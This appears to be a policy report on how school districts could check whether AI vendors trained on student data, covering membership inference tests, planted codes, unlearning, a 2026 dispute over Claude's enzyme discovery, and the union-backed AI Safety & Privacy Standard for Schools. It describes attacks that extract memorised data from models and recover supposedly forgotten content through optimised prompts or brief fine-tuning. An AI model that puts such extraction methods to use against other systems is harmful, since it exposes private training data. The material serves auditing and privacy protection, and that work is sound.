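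Famous books are an extreme case, because the web holds many copies and quotations of them. A general model is unlikely to reproduce a student essay that appeared once among trillions of words. A small grading model is more likely to do so if its maker fine-tuned it on the same few thousand essays several times. Failure to extract an essay doesn't prove that a vendor didn't train on it, since extraction finds only part of what a model has memorised.

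### Membership inference

Membership inference is a more sensitive test because it estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model cannot reproduce it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of the paper's datasets was a set of hospital discharge records.

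To test whether a language model trained on a text, a tester measures the model's loss on it, which is the average error in predicting each word. Early tests flagged any text with a loss below a fixed threshold, but loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A model will have a low loss on a five-paragraph essay full of stock phrases even if it has never seen the essay, and it may have a high loss on a poem that mixes two languages even if it trained on the poem. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that setting a separate threshold for each text greatly improves the results.

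A better test therefore compares the model's loss on a text with the loss one would expect if the model had never seen it. The comparison takes the form of a likelihood ratio:

*ratio = likelihood of this loss if the model trained on the text ÷ likelihood of this loss if it did not*

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model was trained on the text. If the tester knew both likelihoods exactly, no other test based on the loss could detect more cases of training at the same rate of false alarms. In practice, the tester has to estimate them. The standard method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), involves training many similar models, some with the text and some without it, and fitting a bell curve to the losses in each group.

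Suppose, with invented numbers, that models have a loss of around 2.2 on an essay if they trained on it and around 2.6 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The vendor's model has a loss of 2.1 on the essay. A loss of 2.1 is about 20 times more likely for a model that trained on the essay than for one that did not.

The test is expensive because, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes, LiRA relies on hundreds of these comparison models.

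### How well the tests work on language models

A test can have a good average score and still never be reliable enough to support an accusation. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate, the share of training texts the test catches, at a low false-positive rate. For example, the test might wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of texts that were not in the training data. Another common score, the AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text that was not in the training data. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

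Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, applied the LiRA membership inference test to models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and trained the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. They found that the test can succeed on language models, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Even the largest of these models is much smaller than current commercial models, which would be too expensive to retrain hundreds of times.

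Results on fine-tuned models matter more for schools, because an education vendor is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to build its own. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a new test for whether a text was in a model's training data and compares it with older tests that need no comparison models. In one comparison, most of the older tests had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.59, where 0.5 is random guessing. The simplest, which uses only the model's loss on a text, correctly flagged about 15 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others.

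### What a positive result means

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 vendors, 5 percent of which trained on student essays. The test catches 10 percent of those vendors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

| | Trained on essays | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 940.5 | 985.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 5 of the 14.5 flagged vendors cheated, so a positive result means about a 34 percent chance of cheating. That may justify asking questions, but it is a poor basis for ending a contract. A negative result barely changes the odds, since 4.6 percent of the vendors that passed had cheated, compared with 5 percent of all vendors. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of honest vendors and still caught 10 percent of cheats, a positive result would mean about an 84 percent chance of cheating.

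These calculations assume that the auditor knows the false-alarm rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a large commercial model. To measure it, an auditor would have to train the same model repeatedly without the essay and count how often the test still flagged the essay. Outsiders do not know what else was in the training data, and each training run would be far too expensive.

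Many researchers have estimated the rate from texts that cannot be in the training data because they were written after the company finished collecting it. But later texts mention different events, names and dates, so the model's loss on them may differ for reasons unrelated to training. A district that compared its 2024 essays with its 2026 essays would have this problem if teachers had changed the assigned novel in between. Zhang and colleagues also reject comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts, because other people quote and discuss the published work, and the model may have trained on what they wrote. This objection is weaker for student essays, which are rarely published.

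Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests also often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. In their example, an auditor accuses a company in court of unlawfully using sensitive data, and the company discredits the auditor by showing how often the test makes this mistake. School essays are especially prone to this error, since thirty students may answer the same question from the same outline. With such a test, a parent could not prove that a vendor had used one child's essay rather than a classmate's. This might not matter to a district, because training on either essay would break its contract, but it would still have to rule out similar essays from other schools or the web.

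Cost is less of an obstacle for small models. A vendor that had fine-tuned a grading model on a few thousand essays could repeat the fine-tuning many times without one district's essays, and a court could order it to do so. But the vendor would have to hand over its training data, and an inspector could then simply search that data for the essays.

### Planted codes

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem of the unknown false-alarm rate. The owner of the data plants a random code in it, which researchers call a canary. A district could do this as follows:

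1. Before it shares any records, the district generates 1,000 random codes and draws one by lot.
2. It puts that code in the records it sends to the vendor, ideally in essays by an invented student, and deposits a dated copy of the full list with a lawyer.
3. Later, a tester measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes.

If the model never trained on the planted code, it would rate that code likelier than all 999 unused ones only 1 time in 1,000. More generally, the planted code would land in the top *k* of *N* codes by chance at most *k/N* of the time, so it would reach the top ten at most 1 percent of the time. The tester doesn't need to know what else was in the training data or to train another model. The test is valid only if the district draws the code at random and doesn't change the list after seeing the results.

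The 1 in 1,000 is the false-alarm rate, not the probability that the vendor is innocent. If 5 percent of vendors cheat and the planted code catches a tenth of them, a vendor whose planted code ranks first has an 84 percent chance of having cheated, the same as in the stricter test above. With a million codes and the same catch rate, the chance would exceed 99.9 percent.

The main difficulty is getting the model to memorise the code. A single copy may leave no measurable trace, but an engineer might notice hundreds. A few ordinary words in a random order would work better than a nine-digit number, which software that removes personal details would probably delete because it looks like a Social Security number. A vendor whose model shows no preference for the code may still have trained on the essays.

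A district could put a different code in each vendor's copy of its student records. If an AI company's model then ranked one of those codes first, the district would know which vendor's copy the code came from. It would still have to check that a teacher had not pasted the essay containing that code into a personal chatbot account.

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction of long passages as proof of training, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long text it never trained on. With a classroom product, the tester must first make sure that the software is not looking up a stored copy of a student's essay. Zhang and colleagues accept watermarks too, which are detectable patterns that an owner adds to data before releasing it. A district could hardly add one to its students' writing without changing their words.

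| Test | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | The probability it gives each word of a supplied text | Reliable comparison texts |
| Likelihood ratio | The same | Similar training data, the training method and computing power for many models |
| Planted code | The same, for every code on the list | Proof that the district drew the code at random before sharing the records |
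| Extraction | Ordinary prompts and answers | The opening of the text, and assurance that the product is not retrieving a stored copy |

Commercial AI services typically do not reveal the probabilities their models assign to a customer's text, and a grading tool may return only a mark. A district can try to extract training data on its own if the product has a chat function, but it needs the vendor's cooperation or a court order for other tests. If the model belongs to another company, the vendor may be unable to supply the probabilities either.

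### Removing student data from a model

Deleting a student's essay from a company's storage doesn't change a model already trained on it, and the FTC's definition of deletion in the Illuminate order arguably lets a company stop there. The Edmodo order required the company to destroy whole models. Removing the essay's influence while keeping the model is harder.

Retraining from scratch without the essay removes its influence completely. A vendor may be able to afford this for a fine-tuned grading model, because it can go back to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Retraining a general model means repeating a very expensive training run. The vendor also needs the rest of the training data, which it may have had to delete when other districts' contracts ended.

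A company can reduce the computing needed for retraining by dividing the data in advance into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove an essay, it retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth as much computing as retraining all ten. The saving disappears if a departing district's essays are spread across all ten parts, so the company should keep each district's essays together. Each model also learns from less data and will probably be worse. School vendors could use a simpler version, storing the fine-tuning for each district as a separate add-on to a shared model and deleting the add-on when the district leaves. This works only if the vendor separated the data before training.

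The remaining method, approximate unlearning, adjusts the finished model to stop it reproducing particular content, while trying to preserve its other abilities. It takes far less computation than retraining, but the content often survives. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the research, describes a study that recovered 54 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding specially optimised text to prompts, without access to the model's weights. That figure may be too high because, according to the survey, this kind of attack can make a model produce things it never learned. Other studies in the survey restored forgotten content by briefly fine-tuning the model on related, harmless material. The survey concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

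More recent work has found similar problems. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model may pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the content when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that did much better than seven others at forgetting facts about invented authors, a common test of such methods. After the researchers fine-tuned the model once on the removed material, both their method and a leading rival performed worse.

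Some unlearning methods hold up better when a model is retrained. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested this by making models forget facts on five topics, then retraining them on two of those topics to see whether knowledge of the other three returned. The models answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics correctly after 200 steps of retraining, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. With an older method designed to resist this kind of retraining, the paper's measure of recovered knowledge rose to 58 percent.

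These experiments mostly cover facts that a tester can ask about, such as where an invented author was born. A student's essay may have affected the model in ways that no question would reveal, for example by making it slightly harsher on a certain style of writing. If a vendor certifies that it has "unlearned" a district's essays, the district therefore cannot verify the claim, and often the vendor can't either. Anyone who wants certainty would need to ask for the model to be retrained or deleted.

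### The Copenhagen dispute

A dispute in biology shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether a company has used someone's data. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had "autonomously discovered" a group of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was beside a long series of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern resembling the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. About 950 copies of Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours.

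Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzyme system announced as Claude's discovery. His team had studied it for four years without publishing the results, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*). He told the agency that Claude could also access project files in his Google Drive and his Slack messages, and that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses (interview carried by Sabah, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası*, 2026). He was worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his team's work.

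According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Anthropic replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The blog found nothing in the press coverage that settled the question.

The denial is broader than Anthropic's consumer terms, which since 2025 have allowed it to train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), a news site's summary of the dispute, reports that Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. The terms do not show that Anthropic trained on his chats, and the denial may well be accurate, but the only evidence outsiders have for it is the company's own statement. Anthropic's announcement also describes "a single team" that works on everything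 from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, which makes it harder to judge how the company separates that training from its experiments.

Mestre has not accused Anthropic of deliberate copying, and says he cannot show that it used his work. He thinks it more likely that existing scientific knowledge and human direction shaped the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. This is plausible, since the enzyme itself was already known. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

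The tests described above would not have resolved the dispute. A membership test measures whether a model has learned particular wording, but Mestre was concerned about a finding, which a model could express in different words. The drafts were unpublished, so other scientists could not compare them with Anthropic's results. Mestre had apparently not planted a code in them, and a code would have shown only that Claude had trained on the drafts, not that the training had led it to the enzymes. The pattern was also present in the DNA database, where a capable model could have found it without help.

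Mestre said he would stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Few students could stop using software their school requires. Mestre could also notice a possible misuse much more easily than a school district could, because Anthropic had published a result that he could recognise as his own. If a vendor used a district's essays to make its grading model slightly more accurate, teachers would not recognise their students' work in the marks.

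### Auditing a promise not to train

Mestre wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent, publish clear retention policies, and keep the data a model processes to answer a user separate from its training data. He also wants users to be able to check which connected services an AI agent can access. Separating the data matters most for schools because it would give an auditor a clear boundary to inspect.

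To train on student essays, an engineer ordinarily has to copy them from the system that runs the product to the one that trains the models. Storage systems can record who read which files and when. An inspector with those records could look for bulk copying, ask the engineers to explain it, and compare the dates with the company's training runs. This is much cheaper than testing a model, and it would also uncover training on essays from which the company had first removed names. The security audit in the National Data Privacy Agreement would probably miss such copying, but California's older version may give inspectors broad enough access to a vendor's staff and records to find it.

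A training-data log would give the inspector something to compare with those records. For each model, the vendor would list every dataset it used, the source of the data, the date and the permission it relied on. The log could also contain a digital fingerprint of each text, a short code computed from its contents. A district could compute the fingerprints of its own essays and look for matches without the vendor revealing the rest of the data. But changing a single character changes an ordinary fingerprint, so an essay would no longer match once the vendor had removed the student's name. The log should therefore also record which district each text came from.

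A vendor that breaks its promise could also falsify its log. Changing the log later would be harder if the vendor had to deposit a fingerprint of the whole log with an outside body when it trained the model. For a small fine-tuned model, an inspector could also repeat the training from the log and check whether the result closely matches the vendor's model.

Vendors have legitimate reasons not to show their training data to every customer, but an independent inspector could examine it under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether it contained student records. Few districts could pay for this alone, but one inspection could serve every district that had adopted the same agreement with the vendor. The contract would have to give the inspector access to subprocessors too, since the vendor may rely on another company's model. Large AI companies would probably resist this, and a small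 vendor has little power to make them agree.

An inspector has less to check if the AI company stores less student data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic said it would introduce a system, in phases from the autumn, that detects misuse using data held in cloud storage the customer controls. The plan concerns retention and includes no check on training, but it would leave Anthropic with fewer stored student prompts that could end up in a training set. The prompts would still pass through Anthropic's systems for processing.

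Districts could also ask, at little cost, for a contract term requiring the vendor to report the model's loss on any list of short texts the district supplies. A district could then use planted codes to check the vendor's log. If the log does not list the district's records but the district's code has the lowest loss among a million codes, the district has strong evidence that the log is false.

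## The 2026 agreements between teachers' unions and AI companies

In September 2026 Microsoft promised not to train AI models on data from schools that adopt a new set of terms, even with students' names removed. Anthropic accepted the same ban in November. Both companies made the promise to the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training organisation in New York City. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, launched the academy in 2025 with Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the union's New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT). The academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive.

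The terms appear in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), whose ten principles also cover security, human oversight and companion chatbots. Unlike the Student Privacy Pledge, the Standard gives a district a contractual right to enforce the terms once it adds them to its own contract.

### Who has signed

Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed the deal on September 7 and announced it two days later. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reported that the union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. On November 10, the AFT announced that Anthropic had signed.

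OpenAI does not appear to have signed, although Weingarten said in September that both remaining companies had "expressed willingness" to do so. OpenAI offers a version of the National Data Privacy Agreement that covers 16 states, according to its *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more US school districts*. Google, the leading supplier of education technology to American schools, has also not joined.

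Microsoft's signed copy and the National Academy for AI Instruction's signed copy for Anthropic are both dated September 2026 and labelled version 1.0. They have the same definitions and the same basic ban on training. Microsoft's copy also contains details specific to that company, including two concessions. First, Microsoft has until the end of 2027 to obtain a certificate for how it manages AI systems. Second, its public-speaking tools, Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, are exempt from a list of banned practices that includes collecting voiceprints and profiling students over long periods, but they may process only what they need to give the student feedback.

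### The ban on training

The Standard defines student data as any information directly related to an identifiable student, including prompts, AI-generated answers, device identifiers and "memory files", which are the notes a chatbot saves about a user between sessions. A company that is unsure whether something is student data must treat it as student data. A wider category, "Covered Data", also includes what teachers, administrators and the district generate, so a teacher's lesson plans have the same protection as a student's essay.

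Under the Standard, a signatory may not use Covered Data to train, fine-tune, update, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model, even if the data is de-identified or aggregated. It also may not train on synthetic records generated from real ones. The National Data Privacy Agreement, by contrast, lets a vendor train a commercial model on essays it has de-identified.

Without the ban on benchmarking, a company could keep essays out of its training data but still use them to test two models and release the better one.

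Microsoft's ban never expires, and it also covers data the company collected before signing. It binds Microsoft's subprocessors but does not cover an outside company's model that a user has connected. The Standard does not require Microsoft to retrain or destroy a model already trained on school data, although the FTC required this of Edmodo. A court might order this after a breach, but the Standard does not list it as a remedy.

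#### Telemetry

Companies have more freedom with telemetry, which the Standard defines as technical and operational data that nobody could reasonably link to a student or teacher. Suppose a student asks an AI writing tool for comments on a paragraph, then asks for another answer because the first was unhelpful. The paragraph and both answers are Covered Data, but the time each answer took and a record that someone asked twice would probably count as telemetry once the company had removed anything that identified the student.

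A company may use telemetry to fix faults, plan capacity and make "product improvements", but not to train generative models "directly or indirectly". Some uses are hard to classify. If Microsoft used telemetry to find and release the version of a model that produced the fewest repeat requests, it would be improving a product without changing any weights. If it then trained the next version to behave like the released one, it would arguably be using telemetry for training indirectly.

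The restriction also covers only generative models, so Microsoft could train other kinds of model on telemetry, such as one that predicts how much computing power schools will need on a Monday morning. Separate bans on profiling students and inferring their behaviour rule out most of the harmful ones.

The company decides whether its telemetry is properly de-identified and does not have to show a district its method. Sparks points to research in which AI models identified people in anonymised data by combining small details. In her example, one student's essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher asks AI to help write to a child whose parents decided to divorce after such a trip. Researchers have not tested this on student data. The example involves the content of essays and letters, which the Standard protects in any form, while response times reveal much less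 about a child.

#### The safety exception

Microsoft may use Covered Data to detect or prevent harms such as self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and cyberattacks. It must use as little data as possible, keep it only as long as the purpose or the law requires, and keep records showing that it stayed within this exception. Microsoft has the burden of proving that it did.

The exception allows Microsoft to use Covered Data to improve a safety classifier or another safeguard. If the safeguard is a separate classifier that flags messages about suicide, Microsoft can easily keep its training apart from the chatbot's. But the safeguard may be the chatbot's own way of answering such messages. Improving it would then mean changing the generative model, and outsiders could not tell whether the students' messages had affected anything else.

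If the academy asks, a senior Microsoft officer must sign an annual statement confirming that no Covered Data was used for training outside the exception, and that nothing learned from Covered Data passed from safety systems into other models. The officer does not have to sign under penalty of perjury, although vendors would have to under the Naviance settlement in Chicago. The statement goes to the academy, not to districts.

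### Retention and deletion

Districts set retention periods through the product's administrative tools. When a district orders deletion, Microsoft has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. It must also clear its backups on a cycle of no more than 180 days. If the backup period starts when the first one ends, full deletion could take up to 360 days.

This is slow compared with other terms. The National Data Privacy Agreement allows 60 days. In *Claude for Teachers*, a help page on its product for American teachers, Anthropic promises to delete a departing district's data within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Adopting the Standard does not weaken any stricter protection a district already has, so a district with a 60-day limit keeps it.

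Microsoft may also keep data for safety or because of a legal hold, which is a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. An order like the one that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT logs would delay deletion, and the Standard does not require Microsoft to tell the district about the delay.

Two clauses conflict on how long Microsoft must report breaches after a contract ends. One makes the duty last as long as Microsoft or a subprocessor holds the data, while the other ends it after two years, or earlier if no data remains. If an intruder stole a forgotten backup in the third year, Microsoft could cite the second clause. The district could cite the first, along with the document's guiding principle that doubts should be resolved in favour of students, families and teachers.

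### Audits, cures and damages

Microsoft must hold, or be working towards, several independent certifications of its security and privacy management, which would not normally cover model training. The AI management certification comes closest, but if Microsoft meets its target date, it will hold that certification for only about the last eight months of the two-year agreement.

Access logs would be more useful evidence. Microsoft must log every time its staff access Covered Data and let the academy query the logs. But Microsoft has to keep the logs for only 180 days, while the annual statement covers twelve months. If the academy checked the statement at the end of a year, the logs for the first half might no longer exist.

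The terms on subprocessors are stricter than the National Data Privacy Agreement's. Microsoft must publish a current list and give districts a way to receive advance notice of additions. If a district objects and Microsoft cannot satisfy it, the district can cancel the affected product without penalty.

Under the Standard, Microsoft must fix a breach within a period that is "reasonable under the circumstances", with no fixed deadline. The academy may not expel Microsoft for an unfinished repair while the company is working on it diligently. If they disagree, senior representatives must meet before the academy acts. This procedure is sensible for a software fault but suits unlawful training less well, because a model keeps what it has learned after the training stops. But the academy, the AFT or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop prohibited training.

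If Microsoft does not fix a serious breach, the academy can expel it from the Standard and announce the expulsion, usually after giving it five business days to comment. Microsoft must then report its removal on a public web page. A district whose contract includes the terms can also end the contract and seek damages. UFT president Mulgrew emphasised this power when the unions announced the deal, according to the AFT.

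The damages may be small. The Standard sets no amount and leaves districts with the remedies in their own agreements, so any cap on liability in a district's main contract would ordinarily still apply. A district would also struggle to calculate its loss if a company trained a model on its students' essays.

The Standard gives families no express right to sue. It bars outsiders from enforcing its promises on information for families and research into fairness, but has no such general bar for its data terms. Since Covered Data belongs to the customer "and its students", a student might argue, as the student in the Naviance case did, that a district's contract was meant to benefit students.

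Nobody has publicly accused either company of breaking the Standard, and tests of a finished model would rarely show that it had.

### How the terms reach a district

Both signed copies require a company to follow the principles in its dealings with districts that have opted in. The company has 90 days after joining to make the protections available on request. It may write them into a district's existing agreement in different words if the new wording gives at least as much protection, so a district should compare it with the original.

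Microsoft states in its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, that from November 1 districts "can add" the protections without renegotiating their contracts. This matches the signed agreement. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect on that date for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district acted. Districts should rely on the fact sheet instead of Smith's remark.

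The conflict is harder to resolve for Anthropic. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which relies on the AFT's announcement, reports that the Standard applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) also reports that the terms would apply to existing agreements, from November 10. Anthropic may have changed its standard district terms, which would make both accounts correct. A district can ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the Standard is part of its contract.

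Few districts are known to have adopted the terms. On December 2, Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding them to their Microsoft contracts, according to Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools. He gave no number for districts that had added them. Two dozen is about one in 540 of the country's districts, though the terms had been available for only a month. AFT (2026) described the Anthropic agreement as making the Standard enforceable in "thousands" of schools, which is plausible only if the terms apply without schools having to request them.

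The academy's agreement with Microsoft lasts two years, until September 2028, unless both sides renew it in writing. Microsoft can withdraw earlier with 60 days' notice. If the agreement ended, districts that had already put the terms in their contracts should keep them for as long as those contracts last, and the training ban would continue afterwards. Other districts would lose the right to ask for the terms.

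### School uses outside the Standard

The Standard covers only services that use generative AI, that a company designs and markets primarily for education, and that people log into under an agreement between the company and a school or district. It excludes general-purpose products for office work, search, communication and cloud computing, even if schools buy them. The table applies this definition to some ordinary uses, assuming that the district has adopted the terms with both companies.

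| Use | Does the Standard apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A student uses an AI study tool that Microsoft makes for schools | Yes | Primarily educational, with a school login |
| A student drafts an essay with AI help in Word | Probably not | Word is a general productivity product |
| A teacher asks Copilot Chat to summarise notes on a student | Probably not | Copilot Chat is a general assistant |
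| A teacher uploads essays to a Claude for Teachers account that the district manages | Yes | The district holds the agreement |
| A teacher does the same with an individual Claude for Teachers account | Probably not | The agreement is with the teacher |
| A class uses another company's tutor, built on a Claude model | No | The district's contract is with the other company |
| Software without generative AI predicts which students will drop out | No | The definition requires generative AI |
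| A class uses Gemini or ChatGPT | No | Neither Google nor OpenAI has signed |

The exclusion of general products matters most for Microsoft, because students and teachers do much of their work in its office software. Microsoft's usual terms still apply there, and they let an administrator allow some training that the Standard would forbid. It is also unclear which products count as educational. Sparks notes that Microsoft promotes Copilot Notebooks to schools as a workspace built around students' own materials, although office workers use Copilot too. A district that adopts the terms should ask Microsoft for a list of the products it considers educational.

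The main gap in Anthropic's case is individual teacher accounts. In July 2026 the company launched Claude for Teachers, which is free to teachers who prove that they work in an American school. Anthropic promises never to train models on these conversations, and a data processing addendum protects student information. But in August the company clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still violate FERPA, according to Sparks. As with a personal account, the district is not a party to the contract, so it lacks direct control.

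In *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District* (Phillips), a school official describes blocking the product in response to its launch. He considered Claude one of the best AI models available, but objected that Anthropic's examples encouraged teachers to work with assessment data, attendance records and notes from special education meetings.

Anthropic has since introduced a version that districts manage. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, the terms and privacy agreement are with the district, and teachers who signed up with a school email address move into the district's account. The Standard can then apply to their use. The district version does not help in districts that never sign up, or with teachers who use a private email address.

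Sparks lists PowerSchool and Khanmigo, an AI tutor, among the outside vendors whose data handling the agreement covers. The agreement's text supports this only where the vendor is a subprocessor for Microsoft. A district that buys a tutor directly from another company needs separate terms with that company, even if the tutor runs on a Microsoft or Anthropic model.

### The case for the Standard

Weingarten argues that federal health and education privacy laws "never envisioned the advent of AI", and that without new laws a contract is the only way to bind the companies, but she still wants legislation. The unions also did not present the deal as a reason to increase children's use of AI. Mulgrew supports New York City's one-year moratorium on student use of AI, and wants trained teachers to examine the products before anyone considers lifting it. He told reporters that teachers need to be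 able to answer parents who ask what happens to their children's data.

The companies stress trust. Smith said the agreement needed to "have teeth", and Spelhaug told EdSurge that AI was advancing faster than the trust it depends on. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on socially beneficial uses of AI, made a similar point about teachers and school systems. Trust also helps companies sell to schools, particularly since New York and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI in early September.

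The text supports the unions' claim to have won something substantial. After months of negotiation, they secured a stricter limit on training than the one in the National Data Privacy Agreement, and any American district can now ask for it without hiring a lawyer to draft it. Microsoft has also met an early deadline, which required it to publish plain-language explanations of its school AI products within 90 days of signing. It released a guide for parents and teachers on December 2, four days before the deadline.

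### The critics

Josh Golin, executive director of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, praised the unions for acting but thought they should never have had to. According to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, he objected that schools must enforce the contract themselves, which they are "not in a position to do". He wants Congress and the states to set standards for the whole industry that attorneys general and families can enforce in court.

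This objection is persuasive because a district has to request the terms, check the wording, find out which products they cover and notice a breach, and most districts have few staff for this. Wide adoption would weaken the objection a little, but the interest so far suggests that many districts will not even request the terms. Legislation would reach the vendors that never sign, though California took 11 years to enforce its student privacy statute.

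Golin also criticizes the deal for avoiding the question of whether students should use AI at school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI products in schools. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the Standard "a giant nothingburger" because it does not deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being. A data agreement cannot settle whether students should use AI, and the unions are pursuing that question separately. In May, Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools.

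Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, told EdSurge that the Standard is far from the first industry-led effort of its kind. Commenting on an earlier set of company pledges about AI education, she told Education Week (2025) that she would like fewer pledges and more federal checks on what companies promise. The Standard is stronger than a pledge in districts that adopt it, but nobody in government checks compliance with it either.

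The academy also depends on the companies it is supposed to hold to the Standard. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are its partners in a five-year, $23 million programme, and OpenAI provides technical support and credits for its technology. Weingarten praised Anthropic's work on privacy when the company launched Claude for Teachers, four months before it signed anything, and a critic mocked her for this on the National Education Policy Center's website. The critic thought AI companies' demand for data might explain why Anthropic encouraged teachers to upload class rosters and attendance records.

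The funding does not seem to have softened the ban on training. It could matter more in enforcement, because the academy decides whether to request the annual statement, whether a company has fixed a breach and whether to expel a company that helps fund it. Microsoft has also agreed to defend the academy and the AFT, at its own expense, against claims by districts or users over its educational products.

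The Standard deals with this conflict of interest in a different area. Microsoft must pay for an independent study of how well school AI products work for different groups of students. The academy or a university chooses the researchers, who control the methods and publish the results. Microsoft may not influence or delay the study. The Standard has no similar arrangement for checking whether a company has trained on student data.
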